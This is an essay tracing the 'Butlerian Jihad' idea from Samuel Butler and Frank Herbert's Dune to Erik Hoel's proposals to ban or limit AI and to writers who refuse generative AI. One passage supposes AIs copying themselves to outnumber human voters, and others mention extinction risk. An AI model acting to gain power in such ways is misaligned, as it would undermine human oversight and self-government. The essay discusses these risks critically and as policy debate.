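# Calls for a Butlerian Jihad against AI

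## Where the phrase "Butlerian Jihad" comes from

The Butlerian Jihad is an event in the fictional history behind the American writer Frank Herbert's science fiction novel *Dune* (1965) and its five sequels. About ten thousand years before the story opens, people revolted against computers and thinking machines, destroyed them, and made it a religious offence to build them again. Herbert described the revolt only in a glossary, an appendix and passing remarks by characters who live long afterwards. Since the early 2020s, bloggers, academics and columnists have used the name for proposals to ban, destroy or refuse artificial intelligence, and in attacks on such proposals.

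The name probably comes from the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler. Sci Phi Journal treats "Butlerian" as an allusion to him, while *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)*, in the newsletter Pessimists Archive, more cautiously calls one of his letters the supposed inspiration. Herbert's glossary entry doesn't explain the name, so the case for Butler rests mostly on a close resemblance.

### Samuel Butler's war on machines

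Butler was a young Cambridge graduate farming sheep in the British settlement of Canterbury, New Zealand, when he read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. On 13 June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper, The Press, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, which he signed "Cellarius". In it he applies Darwin's theory to machines, arguing that they descend from simple ancestors such as the lever and have changed far faster than animals or plants. He sees usefulness to people as playing the role that natural selection plays for living things. He says the watch, for instance, developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day drive clocks extinct. People also keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and Butler expects that power to become for machines what intellect has been for humans. He therefore concludes that "we are ourselves creating our own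 successors".

Butler expects these successors to treat humans kindly, about as well as humans treat horses and dogs, because they will depend on people to breed, feed and repair them. He thinks people may even be better off. Pessimists Archive summarises the successors as hostile creatures, which the letter does not support. Butler objects to human subservience. He says that more men every day spend their lives tending machines, and that machine supremacy is only a matter of time. He concludes that "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed against them", with no machine spared. If anyone objects that this is impossible, Butler replies that the impossibility proves the enslavement has already begun. This is a bit of a cheat, since he treats both agreement and disagreement as support for his case.

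In a later preface to *Erewhon* (1872), Butler said the letter was the first part of the novel that he wrote. The book is a satire about a traveller who stumbles on a hidden country where illness is a crime. His pocket watch horrifies the people there because a professor had once convinced the country that machines would supplant the human race. The people then destroyed all machinery that had not been in use for more than 271 years and forbade further invention.

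Three chapters, "The Book of the Machines", quote the professor's treatise at length. In the last, titled *The Machines* in Standard Ebooks' edition, the professor discusses the harm his proposal would cause more directly than the 1863 letter did. He admits that suddenly withdrawing steam power would bring anarchy, as though the population had doubled with no extra food. He also sets out the best case for doing nothing: the change will be gradual, the machines will be good masters, food and clothing will be cheaper, and nobody's pride will suffer a sudden shock. He never refutes this case. His argument for destruction ends in a feeling about human standing rather than a prediction of suffering. He says that he shrinks with horror from the thought of his race being surpassed, and that he expects his countrymen to feel the same.

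The professor asks for the destruction of three centuries of inventions, though he would have preferred five. The period is set at 271 years after a long dispute over whether to spare a certain mangle, a machine for pressing laundry. Civil wars follow and nearly ruin the country.

One Erewhonian writes a serious reply, arguing that machines are limbs that people keep outside their bodies. A spade lengthens the forearm, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. By this reasoning, rich people have more limbs than poor people, and only millionaires have the full set. Butler treats this as comedy, but the argument changes the question from what machines will do to humanity to which humans command the machines. Herbert raises the same question in his novels.

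### How far Butler was joking

Butler told Darwin in a letter of 11 May 1872 that the machine theory was "obviously absurd" and that he had first worked it up "for mere fun". He said he had put it in the novel to show how a little ingenuity can make an absurd proposition look plausible. His intended target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which the theologian Joseph Butler defended Christianity by comparing it with the course of nature. Samuel Butler did have a motive to play the idea down, because critics had taken the chapters as mockery of the *Origin* and he was writing to reassure Darwin, whom he revered.

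Butler's other writings on the subject suggest the same, though less directly. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about self-reproducing machines, traces the theme through four pieces he wrote between 1863 and 1872. In the second, an 1865 newspaper letter, he took nearly the opposite view, describing machines as extensions of the body that had helped make people what they are. He argued both sides within about two years, which suggests he was trying out ideas more than campaigning.

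Scholars disagree mainly over the target of the joke. Atmore (2014), in *Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'*, calls *Erewhon* an exercise in irony and leaves open how seriously Butler expected readers to take it, but he takes its arguments seriously. According to one, sensation reduces to physical operations in the brain, and consciousness is a response to sensation and a way of organising it, so a suitable set of physical operations in a machine could be conscious too. Atmore thinks this argument is still current in cognitive science. In his view, Butler is satirising reasoning by analogy, including Darwin's comparison of natural with artificial selection.

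Gillott (2011), in *Death by Mangle*, finds a serious point in the silliest detail, the ban on mangles. Poor women could stay out of the workhouse by using a mangle to take in laundry. Gillott reads the ban as a comment on the Poor Law of 1834 and as the trace of a eugenic outlook that Butler shared. Allen (2023), in *Samuel Butler's Contributions to Biological Philosophy*, describes Butler as "a satirist captured by a serious thought", but Allen is referring to the later books on evolution, where Butler insisted that he was in earnest and readers would not believe him. None of the three treats the smashing of machinery as a policy Butler wanted anyone to adopt.

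### What Herbert's novels say

Herbert's fullest statement on the Jihad is a glossary entry at the back of *Dune*. *Dune notes*, an online collection of passages from the series with commentary, reproduces it. The entry defines the Jihad as "the crusade against computers, thinking machines, and conscious robots" and dates it from 201 to 108 B.G. (before the Guild, the company that later monopolised space travel), a span of 93 years. An appendix on religion mentions "two generations of chaos", which only loosely fits that span. The Jihad's chief commandment remains in the empire's scripture, the Orange Catholic Bible: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind."

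The ban in *Dune* is much narrower than the Erewhonians' ban. People in *Dune* have starships, force-field shields and energy weapons, but they are forbidden to have machines that think.

The subject comes up in the novel's first scene. Gaius Helen Mohiam, a Reverend Mother of the Bene Gesserit, a secretive sisterhood with great political influence, is testing the young hero, Paul Atreides. She tells him that people once handed their thinking to machines in the hope of freedom, but that this "only permitted other men with machines to enslave them". Paul answers with the commandment, worded slightly differently ("a man's mind" where the glossary has "a human mind"). Mohiam says the scripture should have read, "Thou shalt not make a machine to counterfeit a human mind." She thus describes the offence in two ways, first as the machines' owners enslaving other people and then as the imitation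 of the human mind.

The sequels add scattered details. Paul's son Leto II, who carries his ancestors' memories, relives a sermon from the time of the revolt in which the preacher insists that humans must set their own guidelines and that machines cannot do it for them. In *God Emperor of Dune* (1981) Leto, by then a tyrant thousands of years old, says, "The target of the Jihad was a machine-attitude as much as the machines." He explains that humans had set machines to usurp their sense of beauty and their capacity for living judgment. Elsewhere in the novel, he tells a young rebel that machines increase the number of things people do without thinking, and that this is the danger. A reader copied out that exchange for the forum thread *Things we do without thinking*.

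In Herbert's novels, a machine-attitude can persist after the machines are gone. One official repeats the ban on mechanical minds, but everything he does shows that he prefers machines to men and statistics to individuals. In *Chapterhouse: Dune* (1985), a Bene Gesserit leader, Odrade, senses that she has touched the force that drove the Jihad and gives it an unflattering name, "mob motivation".

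No computer rules humanity by force in these passages, a point *Dune notes* emphasizes. Herbert's characters remember that artificial intelligence once "guided" people, which is a strange verb for enslavement or massacre. Paul's sister Alia, who also has ancestral memory, at one point wishes for a compliant machine to advise her and reflects that nobody could ever distrust a machine. She could hardly think so if she remembered a computer that had tried to exterminate mankind. On the other side, the glossary mentions conscious robots, and *God Emperor* contains a vision of machines hunting the last humans in their burrows. But that vision shows a future Leto means to prevent, and it doesn't refer back to the Jihad.

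### The society that replaced the computers

With computers gone, the people of *Dune* trained humans to do their work. Noble houses employ Mentats, who are human calculators, as analysts. The Guild's navigators steer starships using a drug that lets them see a little way into the future. The Bene Gesserit practise politics and run a breeding programme that spans generations. Mohiam, whose Bene Gesserit order was among the institutions that gained most from the revolt, approves of these changes. She tells Paul that the revolt "took away a crutch" and forced human minds to develop.

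DiTommaso (1992), in *History and Historical Effect in Frank Herbert's Dune*, argues that the Jihad is the key to this order. By his account, it brought technology to a specialised and codified halt and raised religion above science. An index lists the acceptable machines, and the Guild keeps higher mathematics largely to itself. An emperor and great noble houses head a rigid class system whose rule is "a place for every man and every man in his place". A labourer on the desert planet Arrakis would probably never earn the fare to leave. Training also depends on rank, so the skills that replaced computers belong mostly to the people who already rule.

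Herbert does not present this society as a good one. He calls the Guild a parasite that has always chosen the safe course, which he says leads to stagnation. The stagnation is broken by Paul's own holy war, which Paul foresees and dreads. But DiTommaso quotes Herbert as saying that humans are not created equal and that attempts to make them so breed injustice. On DiTommaso's reading, Herbert therefore faults the empire because its compartments have closed and the species has stagnated, not because it is hierarchical.

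### The Encyclopedia and the prequels

Much of what people now believe about the Jihad comes from writers other than Herbert. *The Dune Encyclopedia* (1984), edited by the literary scholar Willis McNelly, gave the movement a founder, Jehanne Butler. In the entries that Driftless Area Review's *Commonplace Book* (2026) reprints, the movement loses any higher purpose once she is gone, goes on destroying computers, and fades as it runs out of targets, leaving poverty and a lasting fear of thinking machines. The Bene Gesserit sponsor the campaign, which also rids them of a rival in predicting the future. The enemy is the computer, and there is no robot government. *Dune notes* preserves McNelly's later recollection that he and Herbert had planned a novel about the Jihad, broadly along the Encyclopedia's lines, and that Herbert's death ended the project. McNelly had nothing in writing from Herbert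 about it.

The robot rulers first appear in *Dune: The Butlerian Jihad* (2002), which begins a trilogy by Herbert's son Brian and Kevin J. Anderson. In the opening, which the bookseller Powell's prints as *Princess Irulan writes*, the narrator promises the story of free humans rebelling against "the domination of robots, computers, and cymeks". Cymeks are human brains in mechanical bodies. Omnius, a computer network, ranks above them and has governed most inhabited worlds for centuries. The revolt begins when a robot murders the small son of Serena Butler, after whom this version of the jihad is named. The rebels' first victory is the nuclear destruction of Earth.

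The publisher's description of Herbert and Anderson's *Dune: The Butlerian Jihad* says that they worked from Frank Herbert's notes. *Dune notes* questions whether the notes were substantial, and the plot is hard to reconcile with Alia's trust in machines. Still, the novel keeps some of the older idea, Mohiam's "other men with machines", as background to the robot war. Before Omnius took control, twenty ambitious humans had used thinking machines to seize a complacent empire, and Omnius overthrew them only because they had given it too much autonomy.

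### Two readings

Herbert's text supports two readings of the Jihad. In the first, it was a war on machines. The glossary calls it a crusade against them, and the commandment forbids making a certain kind of machine, whoever makes it and for whatever purpose. O'Reilly's *Frank Herbert*, a study of the novelist, suggests that the idea may have come directly from the fear of computers in Herbert's culture.

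On the other reading, it was a revolt against the people who ruled by means of machines. *'Dune' tried to warn us against AI*, in Popular Science, argues that humanity feared AI less than it feared those who designed and controlled it. (It also suggests that Herbert had a practical motive, since a ban on thinking machines let him leave them out and write about power among humans.) Herbert's non-fiction also leans towards this reading. In *Without Me You're Nothing*, a guide to home computers quoted in *Dune notes*, he says of computer intelligence defeating human intelligence that "it ain't gonna happen". He blames how people use their tools and what they believe about them, and questions the power structures that have grown up around such systems.

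Leto's remark in *God Emperor* allows both readings, since he names the attitude "as much as" the machines. But the readings lead to different demands. If the offence is building a machine in the likeness of a mind, public ownership or careful regulation cannot excuse it, and the natural remedy is a lasting ban. If the offence is rule by the machines' owners, a thinking machine under different control might be acceptable, and destroying machines might free nobody. The novels give some support to that last possibility, since an emperor, a guild and a sisterhood divided power among themselves after the computers were gone. Later writers who use the phrase are split in the same way, with some quoting the commandment against AI itself and others quoting Mohiam against the companies that own it.

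## Erik Hoel's proposal to ban AI on moral grounds

The neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel published *We need a Butlerian Jihad against AI* in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, on 30 June 2021. The essay opens and closes with Herbert's commandment against AI. Hoel wants a ban on research into strong AI, his term for AI general enough to reason, think and act in the world as a human does. He counted OpenAI's text generator GPT-3, then about a year old, among the best systems of the day, and judged that such systems were not yet strong, "although they may be getting close".

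Others had already asked governments to slow or regulate AI, mostly because it might kill everyone. Hoel thinks that is a poor argument for a ban and wants to argue for one on moral principle instead.

### Why Hoel thinks the warnings failed

By 2021 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the businessman Elon Musk had warned for years about existential risk from AI. Hoel thinks their warnings achieved little. His main evidence is Musk's remark to the podcaster Joe Rogan that he had tried to get people to slow down and that "nobody listened".

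Hoel blames the temperament and style of argument of the people warning about AI. He writes that they are "basically, nerds" who like AI, enjoy working on it and want the futuristic robots that come with it. They object only to the scenario in which a system keeps improving itself until it becomes a superintelligence and destroys humanity. They also argue in terms of probability and utility, which he thinks fails to move most people.

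The point about temperament is a fair description, but it does not affect whether the warnings are true. It may even count in their favour, since someone who would love to have a technology and still calls it too dangerous is arguing against his own wishes. A reader commenting on the essay in The Intrinsic Perspective added that only a techno-optimist could find the threat believable.

Later events count against the point about persuasion. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon quit the AI company Anthropic and said that almost everyone at the big AI companies believes their technology could kill every human. Merchant (2026), in *AI may "kill all humans," industry leaders say*, describes the "feverish news cycle" that followed. At about the same time, Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced an outright ban on superintelligence in the US Congress, according to *AI 185 Preference Cascade*,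 a weekly round-up on the forum LessWrong. AI was far more capable by then, and Coxon's warning came from inside the industry, so the argument from extinction may have needed better evidence more than a new moral vocabulary.

### The arithmetic of expected deaths

The calculations that Hoel attacks come from Rob Reid, a science fiction writer and podcaster. Reid multiplies the probability of a disaster by the number of people it would kill, which gives an expected number of deaths. He begins with particle colliders. The astronomer Martin Rees had pointed out that some experiments create conditions with no precedent in nature, and prevailing estimates put the odds of their destroying the Earth at one in 50 million. With about 6 billion people alive, the sum is:

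6,000,000,000 × 1/50,000,000 = 120 expected deaths

Nobody would fund an experiment that was certain to kill 120 bystanders, so Reid asks why anyone should accept its probabilistic equivalent.

He then supposes that people could be 99.999 percent sure that superintelligence will not destroy the world. The remaining 0.001 percent, multiplied by 7.5 billion people, is 75,000 expected deaths, or 25 times the toll of the September 11 attacks. At 99 percent confidence, the figure is 75 million, about the scale of the Second World War. For comparison, Reid puts the yearly odds of escaping a catastrophic asteroid at "eight nines", or 75 expected deaths a year, and governments spend money to improve those odds.

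Hoel replies that these deaths are only calculated, and that equally speculative benefits can cancel them. Suppose the collider has a one in a billion chance of leading to faster-than-light travel, and that humanity then spreads across the stars and adds a trillion lives. That amounts to 1,000 expected lives, more than the 120 expected deaths. AI could likewise end poverty, settle other planets or make nuclear war less likely by easing resource shortages. He calls such possibilities "existential upside". He concludes that the equation never ends and is useless, since anyone can answer an imagined dystopia with an imagined utopia.

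Hoel counts future people among the experiment's benefits but not among the disaster's losses, even though the disaster would also destroy whatever future humanity would have had without the experiment. If that future held as many lives as faster-than-light travel would add, the expected loss would be at least 20 times the expected gain, because the one in 50 million chance of disaster is 20 times the one in a billion chance of success.

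Hoel also objects that some bets are wrong at any odds. He imagines tossing a biased coin that cures one sick person if it lands one way and kills all of humanity if it lands the other. At a couple of trillion to one in favour of the cure, the expected value is positive, yet most people would refuse to toss it. He credits the philosopher John Searle with the same point about rationality, that no odds would make it rational for a parent to bet a child's life for a quarter.

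Taken strictly, Searle's rule forbids too much. It would stop parents from driving their children to get ice cream, because the trip slightly risks a child's life for a small pleasure. But the rule seems much more plausible when the odds are bad or everyone's life is at stake. It also undermines Hoel's first objection. If no benefit can justify gambling with all of humanity, then the utopias he describes cannot offset the danger of AI. Existential risk would then supply a moral principle against building AI, without the calculations he dislikes or the other arguments in his essay.

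### Larger risks, and the case for waiting

Hoel wrote that most people who worried about runaway superintelligence openly gave it a low probability. Some estimates are now very high. A researcher who responded to Imagining the Digital Future wrote that human disempowerment and extinction "could be more likely than not" without a change of course. In *Would You Board a Plane With a 10% Chance of Crashing?*, the political blogger BrooklynDad_Defiant! (2026) discussed a Nobel laureate's estimate of 10 to 20 percent. These are personal judgements, with no record of past superintelligences to check them against.

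Even so, they change the calculation. A 10 percent chance of killing 8 billion people is 800 million expected deaths. A utopia with a one in a billion chance would have to contain 800 quadrillion lives to offset them. A utopia with a 50 or 90 percent chance could still offset them, and many AI developers believe in something like that. But then the two sides have to argue about evidence on how hard the systems are to control and how likely the benefits are. Hoel's objection works against tiny, made-up probabilities, but it doesn't show that every estimate of AI's risks and benefits is worthless.

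Another reader of the essay argued that AI's existential upside need not cancel out its existential risk, because the upside would be just as "ripe for plucking" centuries from now. The choice is therefore between building AI now and building it later, and a long pause would remove much of the danger while giving up little of the upside.

A ban on AI would deprive people alive today of real benefits. The science fiction writer Jetse de Vries, who answered Hoel on 4 July 2021 in *A Proposal to ban AI research as "A Sound of Thunder"*, estimated that self-driving cars could save at least 135,000 lives a year, a tenth of all road deaths. Hoel exempts self-driving cars, so this loss is not an objection to his proposal. In *Stop!*, the investor Geoff Ralston (2026) makes a similar distinction, asking companies to abandon self-improving AI but keep building specialised systems such as AlphaFold,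 which predicts protein structures.

If a year's delay leads to 135,000 deaths, which is De Vries's figure, it still saves lives on balance among the 8 billion people alive if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.0017 percentage points. At the other extreme, suppose that strong AI would prevent every death, roughly 60 million a year. Each year of delay would then have to lower the risk by more than 0.75 points. Someone who expects 20 years of safety work to cut the risk from 10 percent to 5 expects a reduction of 0.25 points a year on average, which is well above the first threshold but below the second. Counting future generations makes the case for delay much stronger, unless some other catastrophe that AI could have prevented comes first.

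Waiting keeps most of the benefits of AI for humanity as a whole, but if the pause lasts "a few centuries", as the reader suggests, no one alive today will get any of them. A pause also differs from what Hoel demands, because if a machine mind is wrong in itself, it will still be wrong when the pause ends.

### Failed minds and robotic slaves

Hoel's own case begins with the research. He recalls a scene in Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* in which early robots smash their own limbs trying to escape from a laboratory. He thinks there are vastly more ways to build a deranged mind than a balanced one, so researchers would have to make many deranged minds before they made a balanced one. They would have to kill each failure or alter its brain so much that they might as well have killed it.

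If the prototypes can suffer, this is a serious objection. De Vries agrees that people should try not to create abominations, but thinks the benefits of AI could outweigh the harm. He compares the failures to children with severe illnesses, whose existence nobody treats as a reason to stop having children. The comparison is weak because parents do not produce children in series and destroy the failures. Another of Hoel's critics, in the comments, doubts that making synthetic minds would cause as much harm as evolution caused trillions of our ancestors. That is probably true, but nobody chose to cause the harm done by evolution.

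The argument's weak point is its condition that the prototypes can feel, since deleting a broken program that feels nothing wrongs nobody. One critic, a reader writing in November 2021, also expected AI to arrive differently. He or she predicted that it would overtake human abilities one at a time, wherever there was money in it, and that attempts to build "conscious Frankensteins in a lab" would remain academic exercises. Hoel largely agreed, though he still thought strong AI deserved the attention.

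Hoel also asks what anyone would do with strong AI "besides effectively have robotic slaves". A commenter replied that machines aren't humans and accused him of crypto-Christianity. The commenter missed that the argument is conditional. If a being's interests matter, enslaving it would be wrong, whatever its body is made of.

Philosophers have since developed the point more carefully. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that if people create AI systems that merit moral consideration, they will find it extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and being endangered by them. Developers who want to keep a powerful system safe may confine it, watch it constantly, rewrite its goals and shut it down. These measures are routine for software but would be deeply wrong if used on a person. This gives Hoel a good reason to avoid making machines with moral standing,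 but not to forbid capable machines that lack it.

### Strong AI as an abomination

Hoel then argues that strong AI is "immoral just in its existence", even if nobody mistreats it, because it is an abomination. It did not evolve, is not a mammal, and does not share our history or the structure of our brains. It will have no parents, and no mother will carry it, feed it milk or make faces at it.

Hoel anticipates the objection that "abomination" is religious language. He replies that the international community already considers human-animal hybrids abominations and, to preserve human dignity, refuses to make them even though scientists could. He argues that opponents of AI should take the same stance.

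The law is more permissive than that. No global treaty bans human-animal hybrids, and national rules differ. Canada's Assisted Human Reproduction Act of 2004 makes it a crime to create one for reproduction. Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, as amended in 2008, allows licensed scientists to create embryos that mix human and animal material, but not to keep them beyond 14 days or place them in a womb. The International Society for Stem Cell Research revised its guidelines in May 2021, a month before Hoel's essay. The new guidelines allow experiments on chimeras, which are animals or embryos with both human and animal cells, after specialist review. They rule out transferring such embryos to a human or great ape uterus, and breeding chimeras that might carry human eggs or sperm.

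These rules reflect broad agreement that certain creatures should never be born, but they permit much of the research, which is roughly the opposite of what Hoel wants for AI. AI rules that closely followed the hybrid rules would allow work on machine minds up to some limit and forbid the steps beyond it.

A deeper problem with the analogy is that people object to a human-animal hybrid because it is uncomfortably close to us, whereas Hoel objects to strong AI because it is too remote. The hybrid would be a mammal, with parents of a sort, an evolved body and a brain much like ours. It would have most of the things whose absence, in Hoel's view, makes strong AI an abomination. The two cases share only the claim that each debases humanity, and he needs a separate argument for that.

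The bioethicist Leon Kass had defended this sort of reaction in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), an essay against human cloning. He conceded that revulsion is not an argument and that people have calmly accepted things that once repelled them. But he held that in crucial cases repugnance expresses a wisdom that reason cannot fully put into words. His examples included incest and cannibalism, whose horror he thought went beyond any list of their harms. Hoel takes a similar view when he asks for moral axioms that people cannot reach "solely with reason".

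The philosopher Martha Nussbaum made the opposing case in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004). She traces disgust to a wish to distance ourselves from our own animal bodies and from contamination, and notes that societies have projected it onto Jews, women, gay men and people of low caste. The people who felt this disgust were quite sure of themselves. Nussbaum therefore thinks disgust is a bad basis for law. She trusts indignation more, because it concerns a harm or injustice that others can examine. A commenter objected to Hoel on related grounds, saying that people had used arguments from human exceptionalism to ban embryonic stem cell research and excuse the abuse of animals.

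Nussbaum's argument is stronger than Kass's, at least where a law is at stake, because Kass offers no way to tell wise repugnance from the foolish kind while people are still feeling it. A strong reaction is still a good reason to look for the harm behind it, and Hoel does point to a possible one. Most items on his list are weak on their own, since nobody would call a child from an artificial womb an abomination for never having had mother's milk. But in a reply to a commenter, he says a conscious machine is extremely unlikely to have the mind of a "warm fuzzy mammal capable of love". If he is right, people would share the world with capable beings who had no built-in care for them. Other people can assess that concern, but it is an argument about danger, which is the kind Hoel set out to replace.

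### Human work and machine consciousness

Hoel also argues that strong AI would debase people by outdoing them. He foresees a "semantic apocalypse" if AI writes better poems, essays and articles than humans do. He asks whether anyone wants a "human-made" sticker on novels and at the start of film credits, and answers, like Herman Melville's clerk Bartleby, that he would prefer not to.

This part of the essay has lasted well, and it does not depend on what a machine feels. It also doesn't depend on the machine being strong AI. A program that could do nothing except write excellent novels would be specialised, so Hoel's ban would probably let it through, and it would still do the damage he describes. His later writing follows the complaint beyond strong AI. In March 2024 he published an essay in The New York Times about AI-generated "garbage" polluting culture, and the consultant Dennis McDonald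 responded with a post under the title *Here Comes the Anti-AI Butlerian Jihad!*

Hoel bases his last argument on the lack of an accepted scientific theory of consciousness, without which nobody can tell whether a strong AI would experience anything. He proposes that people treat consciousness, like the human body, as something sacred that researchers may not "fiddle around with randomly in a lab".

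The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger had published a more precise version of this idea a few months earlier. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), he called for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that directly aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it. He worries that, because software is easy to copy, one mistake could create enormous numbers of beings in distress, perhaps in forms humans would fail to recognise. When a commenter mentioned Metzinger's campaign, Hoel replied that he had not known of it and was glad to hear of it.

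The two proposals overlap less than this suggests. Metzinger asks for a pause with an end date, during which researchers could learn more about consciousness and suffering. He would not object on these grounds to a highly intelligent machine that felt nothing. Hoel wants a lasting prohibition and told the same commenter that intelligence alone can raise strong moral problems. Metzinger also argues by weighing a risk of harm, an approach Hoel rejects, although the harm in this case would be to machines.

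Metzinger's argument is better for the narrower purpose of protecting possible minds, because he names the harm and identifies what would change his view. Others have continued this line of argument. In *Why and How Not to Build a Conscious Robot*, The Good Determinist (2026) argues against the view that consciousness is good whatever a being experiences, and advises developers not to give robots the capacities that go with consciousness in animals. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) observes that fear of AI has dominated AI ethics, which may explain why the machines' interests got so little attention.

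### What the ban would cover

Hoel gives the actual prohibition only a few sentences. He would ban research towards strong AI and exempt specialised systems, with self-driving cars as his example. He would also put the burden of proof on developers. Anyone making an AI would have to show that:

- it cannot do certain things;
- it cannot pass certain general tests;
- it is "specialized in some fundamental way";
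- it is "absolutely not conscious in the way humans are".

He names neither the forbidden abilities nor the tests, and he does not say who would judge the results.

Within days, De Vries saw the main difficulty, which is that a developer has to build a system before finding out whether it can pass a forbidden test. If it passes, someone must decide whether to destroy it, which would be another of the killings that Hoel condemns. The requirement about consciousness is a worse problem, because Hoel says that science has no theory of consciousness but asks companies for proof that only such a theory could provide. Read literally, this requirement would stop all AI development, including self-driving cars. De Vries concluded that only a total ban would give certainty, and that it had almost no chance of being adopted.

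A regulator could rescue part of the scheme by relying on things that are easier to measure, such as the computing power used in training. Hoel moved in this direction in the comments, where he wrote that only the biggest technology companies would have the computing power and expertise to train very large systems, so they could be regulated like any other industry. To critics who thought bans hopeless, he cited the prohibition of biological weapons and said that no major state has an ongoing programme. But the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge programme for years after signing the 1972 convention. De Vries objected that some countries would never sign a treaty banning AI, and that North Korea, for one, would use the moratorium to try to get ahead of its enemies.

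One commenter objected to the exemption, warning that work on self-driving cars and GPT-3 would strengthen the components of strong AI until somebody assembled them. The warning was a good one for language models. They began as programs that predict text and became general as they grew larger, with no obvious moment at which a developer crossed from permitted to forbidden work.

### Hoel's position in 2025 and 2026

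Hoel came to take extinction more seriously, arguing in a later podcast interview, EconTalk's *Erik Hoel on the Threat to Humanity from AI*, that people should treat AI as an existential threat. In *How to Prevent the Coming Inhuman Future*, he grouped AI with genetic engineering and "brain-tampering" and argued that the most neglected long-term goal is for humanity to remain human.

His views on machine consciousness changed more. In 2021 he had said that nobody could know whether a strong AI would have experiences. In September 2025 he argued against treating chatbots as conscious in a post in The Intrinsic Perspective, and in December he claimed to have proved that they are not. In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, Hoel (2025) considers large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He asks what any testable theory of consciousness would have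 to look like, rather than relying on a particular one.

Testing such a theory means comparing two things. The theory looks at a system's inner workings and predicts what it is experiencing. The experimenter looks at its behaviour, such as a person's report of seeing red, and infers what it is experiencing. Hoel writes both as functions from observations *O* to experiences *E*:

*pred*: *O* → *E* and *inf*: *O* → *E*

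If the two always disagree, the theory is false. Hoel then replaces the LLM with other systems that give the same output as the LLM for every input. A mathematical theorem guarantees that a very wide neural network with a single hidden layer can imitate the LLM to any desired accuracy. A lookup table, which lists the reply to every possible prompt, can in turn imitate that network.

Since the behaviour is identical in all three, so is the evidence for consciousness. If a theory implies that the LLM is conscious but the lookup table is not, its prediction changes while the evidence stays the same, and the mismatch refutes it. If it implies that all three are conscious, it depends only on behaviour, which is also the only evidence, so no experiment could contradict it. Hoel calls such a theory trivial. He concludes that no testable and non-trivial theory could imply that an LLM is conscious.

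He thinks humans can escape because they learn all the time. A fixed table might match what a person would say at one moment, but it would not change with experience as the person does. An LLM in use does not change either; it rereads the whole conversation each time it replies.

Hoel's step from "no testable theory" to "not conscious" depends on his explicit assumption that trivial theories are false. A critic can reject that assumption, since there may be facts that no experiment would reveal. *Did Erik Hoel just disprove LLM consciousness?*, a reply on Substack, objects that he has ruled out two established positions in advance: illusionism, roughly the view that consciousness as people usually conceive it is an illusion, and interactionist dualism, the view that a non-physical mind acts on the body. The proof covers only a bare model after training, and Hoel says that continual learning,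 which AI companies are trying to achieve, could change the result.

If the proof works, it removes much of his 2021 case as it applies to present chatbots, because discarding a failed LLM would not be killing and selling its labour would not be slavery. The 2021 essay warned against putting minds into machines, but by June 2026 he had a different concern. In *Don't dethrone consciousness!*, he accepts that LLMs are intelligent but denies that they are conscious. He fears that AI is moving the running of civilisation from conscious beings to unconscious machines, and that people will come to think consciousness unimportant.

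Hoel still favored prohibition on 15 September 2026, when he published *Humanity's Flight 93 Moment* in The Intrinsic Perspective with the subtitle "It's time to ban smart machines making smarter machines". Five years earlier, he had teased critics of this runaway process for worrying about something so hypothetical.

In November 2026, in *Introducing: Qualiaphobic AI*, Hoel (2026) proposed an engineering remedy for the problem of machine minds: building systems so inhospitable to consciousness that no present or future theory could attribute it to them. The name comes from qualia, the philosophers' term for felt experiences. Developers might alter a network so that popular theories no longer apply to it, make its design more like a lookup table, or break up any experience it might have. Hoel is clearly less confident here than in the disproof. He concedes that the case for AI consciousness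 "has objectively gotten stronger in the past year" and that no single paper is likely to settle the debate.

It also gives developers a way to meet the hardest part of his old burden of proof, because they would design systems to lack consciousness instead of having to detect it afterwards. It is unclear whether such systems would still be useful. If they were, his arguments about failed minds and slaves would no longer support a ban. His arguments about human work would still apply, since a machine without feelings could still produce novels in huge numbers.

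Hoel then turned to the law with Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue against legal personhood for AI. They think current systems are unlikely to be conscious, and that any consciousness these systems did have would be the wrong kind for personhood. In his summary of the paper, *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, Hoel warns that AIs with the vote could copy themselves and outnumber human voters. He is more immediately worried about proposals in Delaware for AI-run companies, because the AI would acquire the rights that companies already have, including the right to spend money on elections. Hoel and Aguirre want AI systems to stay under human control, be listed in a register, make decisions that a court can read, and have qualiaphobic designs,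 but they do not ask anyone to stop building AI.

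## Writers and teachers who refuse to use generative AI

Hoel asked governments to outlaw a line of research. Other writers use Herbert's phrase for a much smaller step. They stop using generative AI (systems that produce text, pictures, sound or code on request) and try to persuade their students or their profession to stop too. They can start immediately, without a treaty or a theory of consciousness, but everyone else can keep using generative AI.

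### Settecase's qualified jihad

In *Do We Need Our Own Butlerian Jihad? (Kind Of)*, the philosophy blogger Parker Settecase (2024) answers "yeah, we do—or we will soon". He defines the fictional Jihad as a human revolt against AI machines, specifically those made to mimic the human mind. He quotes Paul's exchange with the Reverend Mother and borrows her word "counterfeit" when he writes that the victors forbade machines that "mimic or counterfeit a human mind". He also thinks the story warns people to fear evil machines less than evil humans who use machines to control others.

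"Counterfeit" suits Settecase's target better than "likeness" does, because a program can pass for a mind without having one. He calls AI "strong" if it is conscious and "weak" if it isn't, whereas Hoel used "strong" for general ability. Settecase also distinguishes narrow AI, which is good at one task, from artificial general intelligence, which would be good in every area the human mind is. The AI feared in science fiction is usually both conscious and general. Settecase thinks narrow, weak AI is already causing havoc, and he blames generative AI for most of it.

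This nearly reverses Hoel's proposal, which exempted specialised systems. For Settecase, a program that only wrote novels would be a prime offender.

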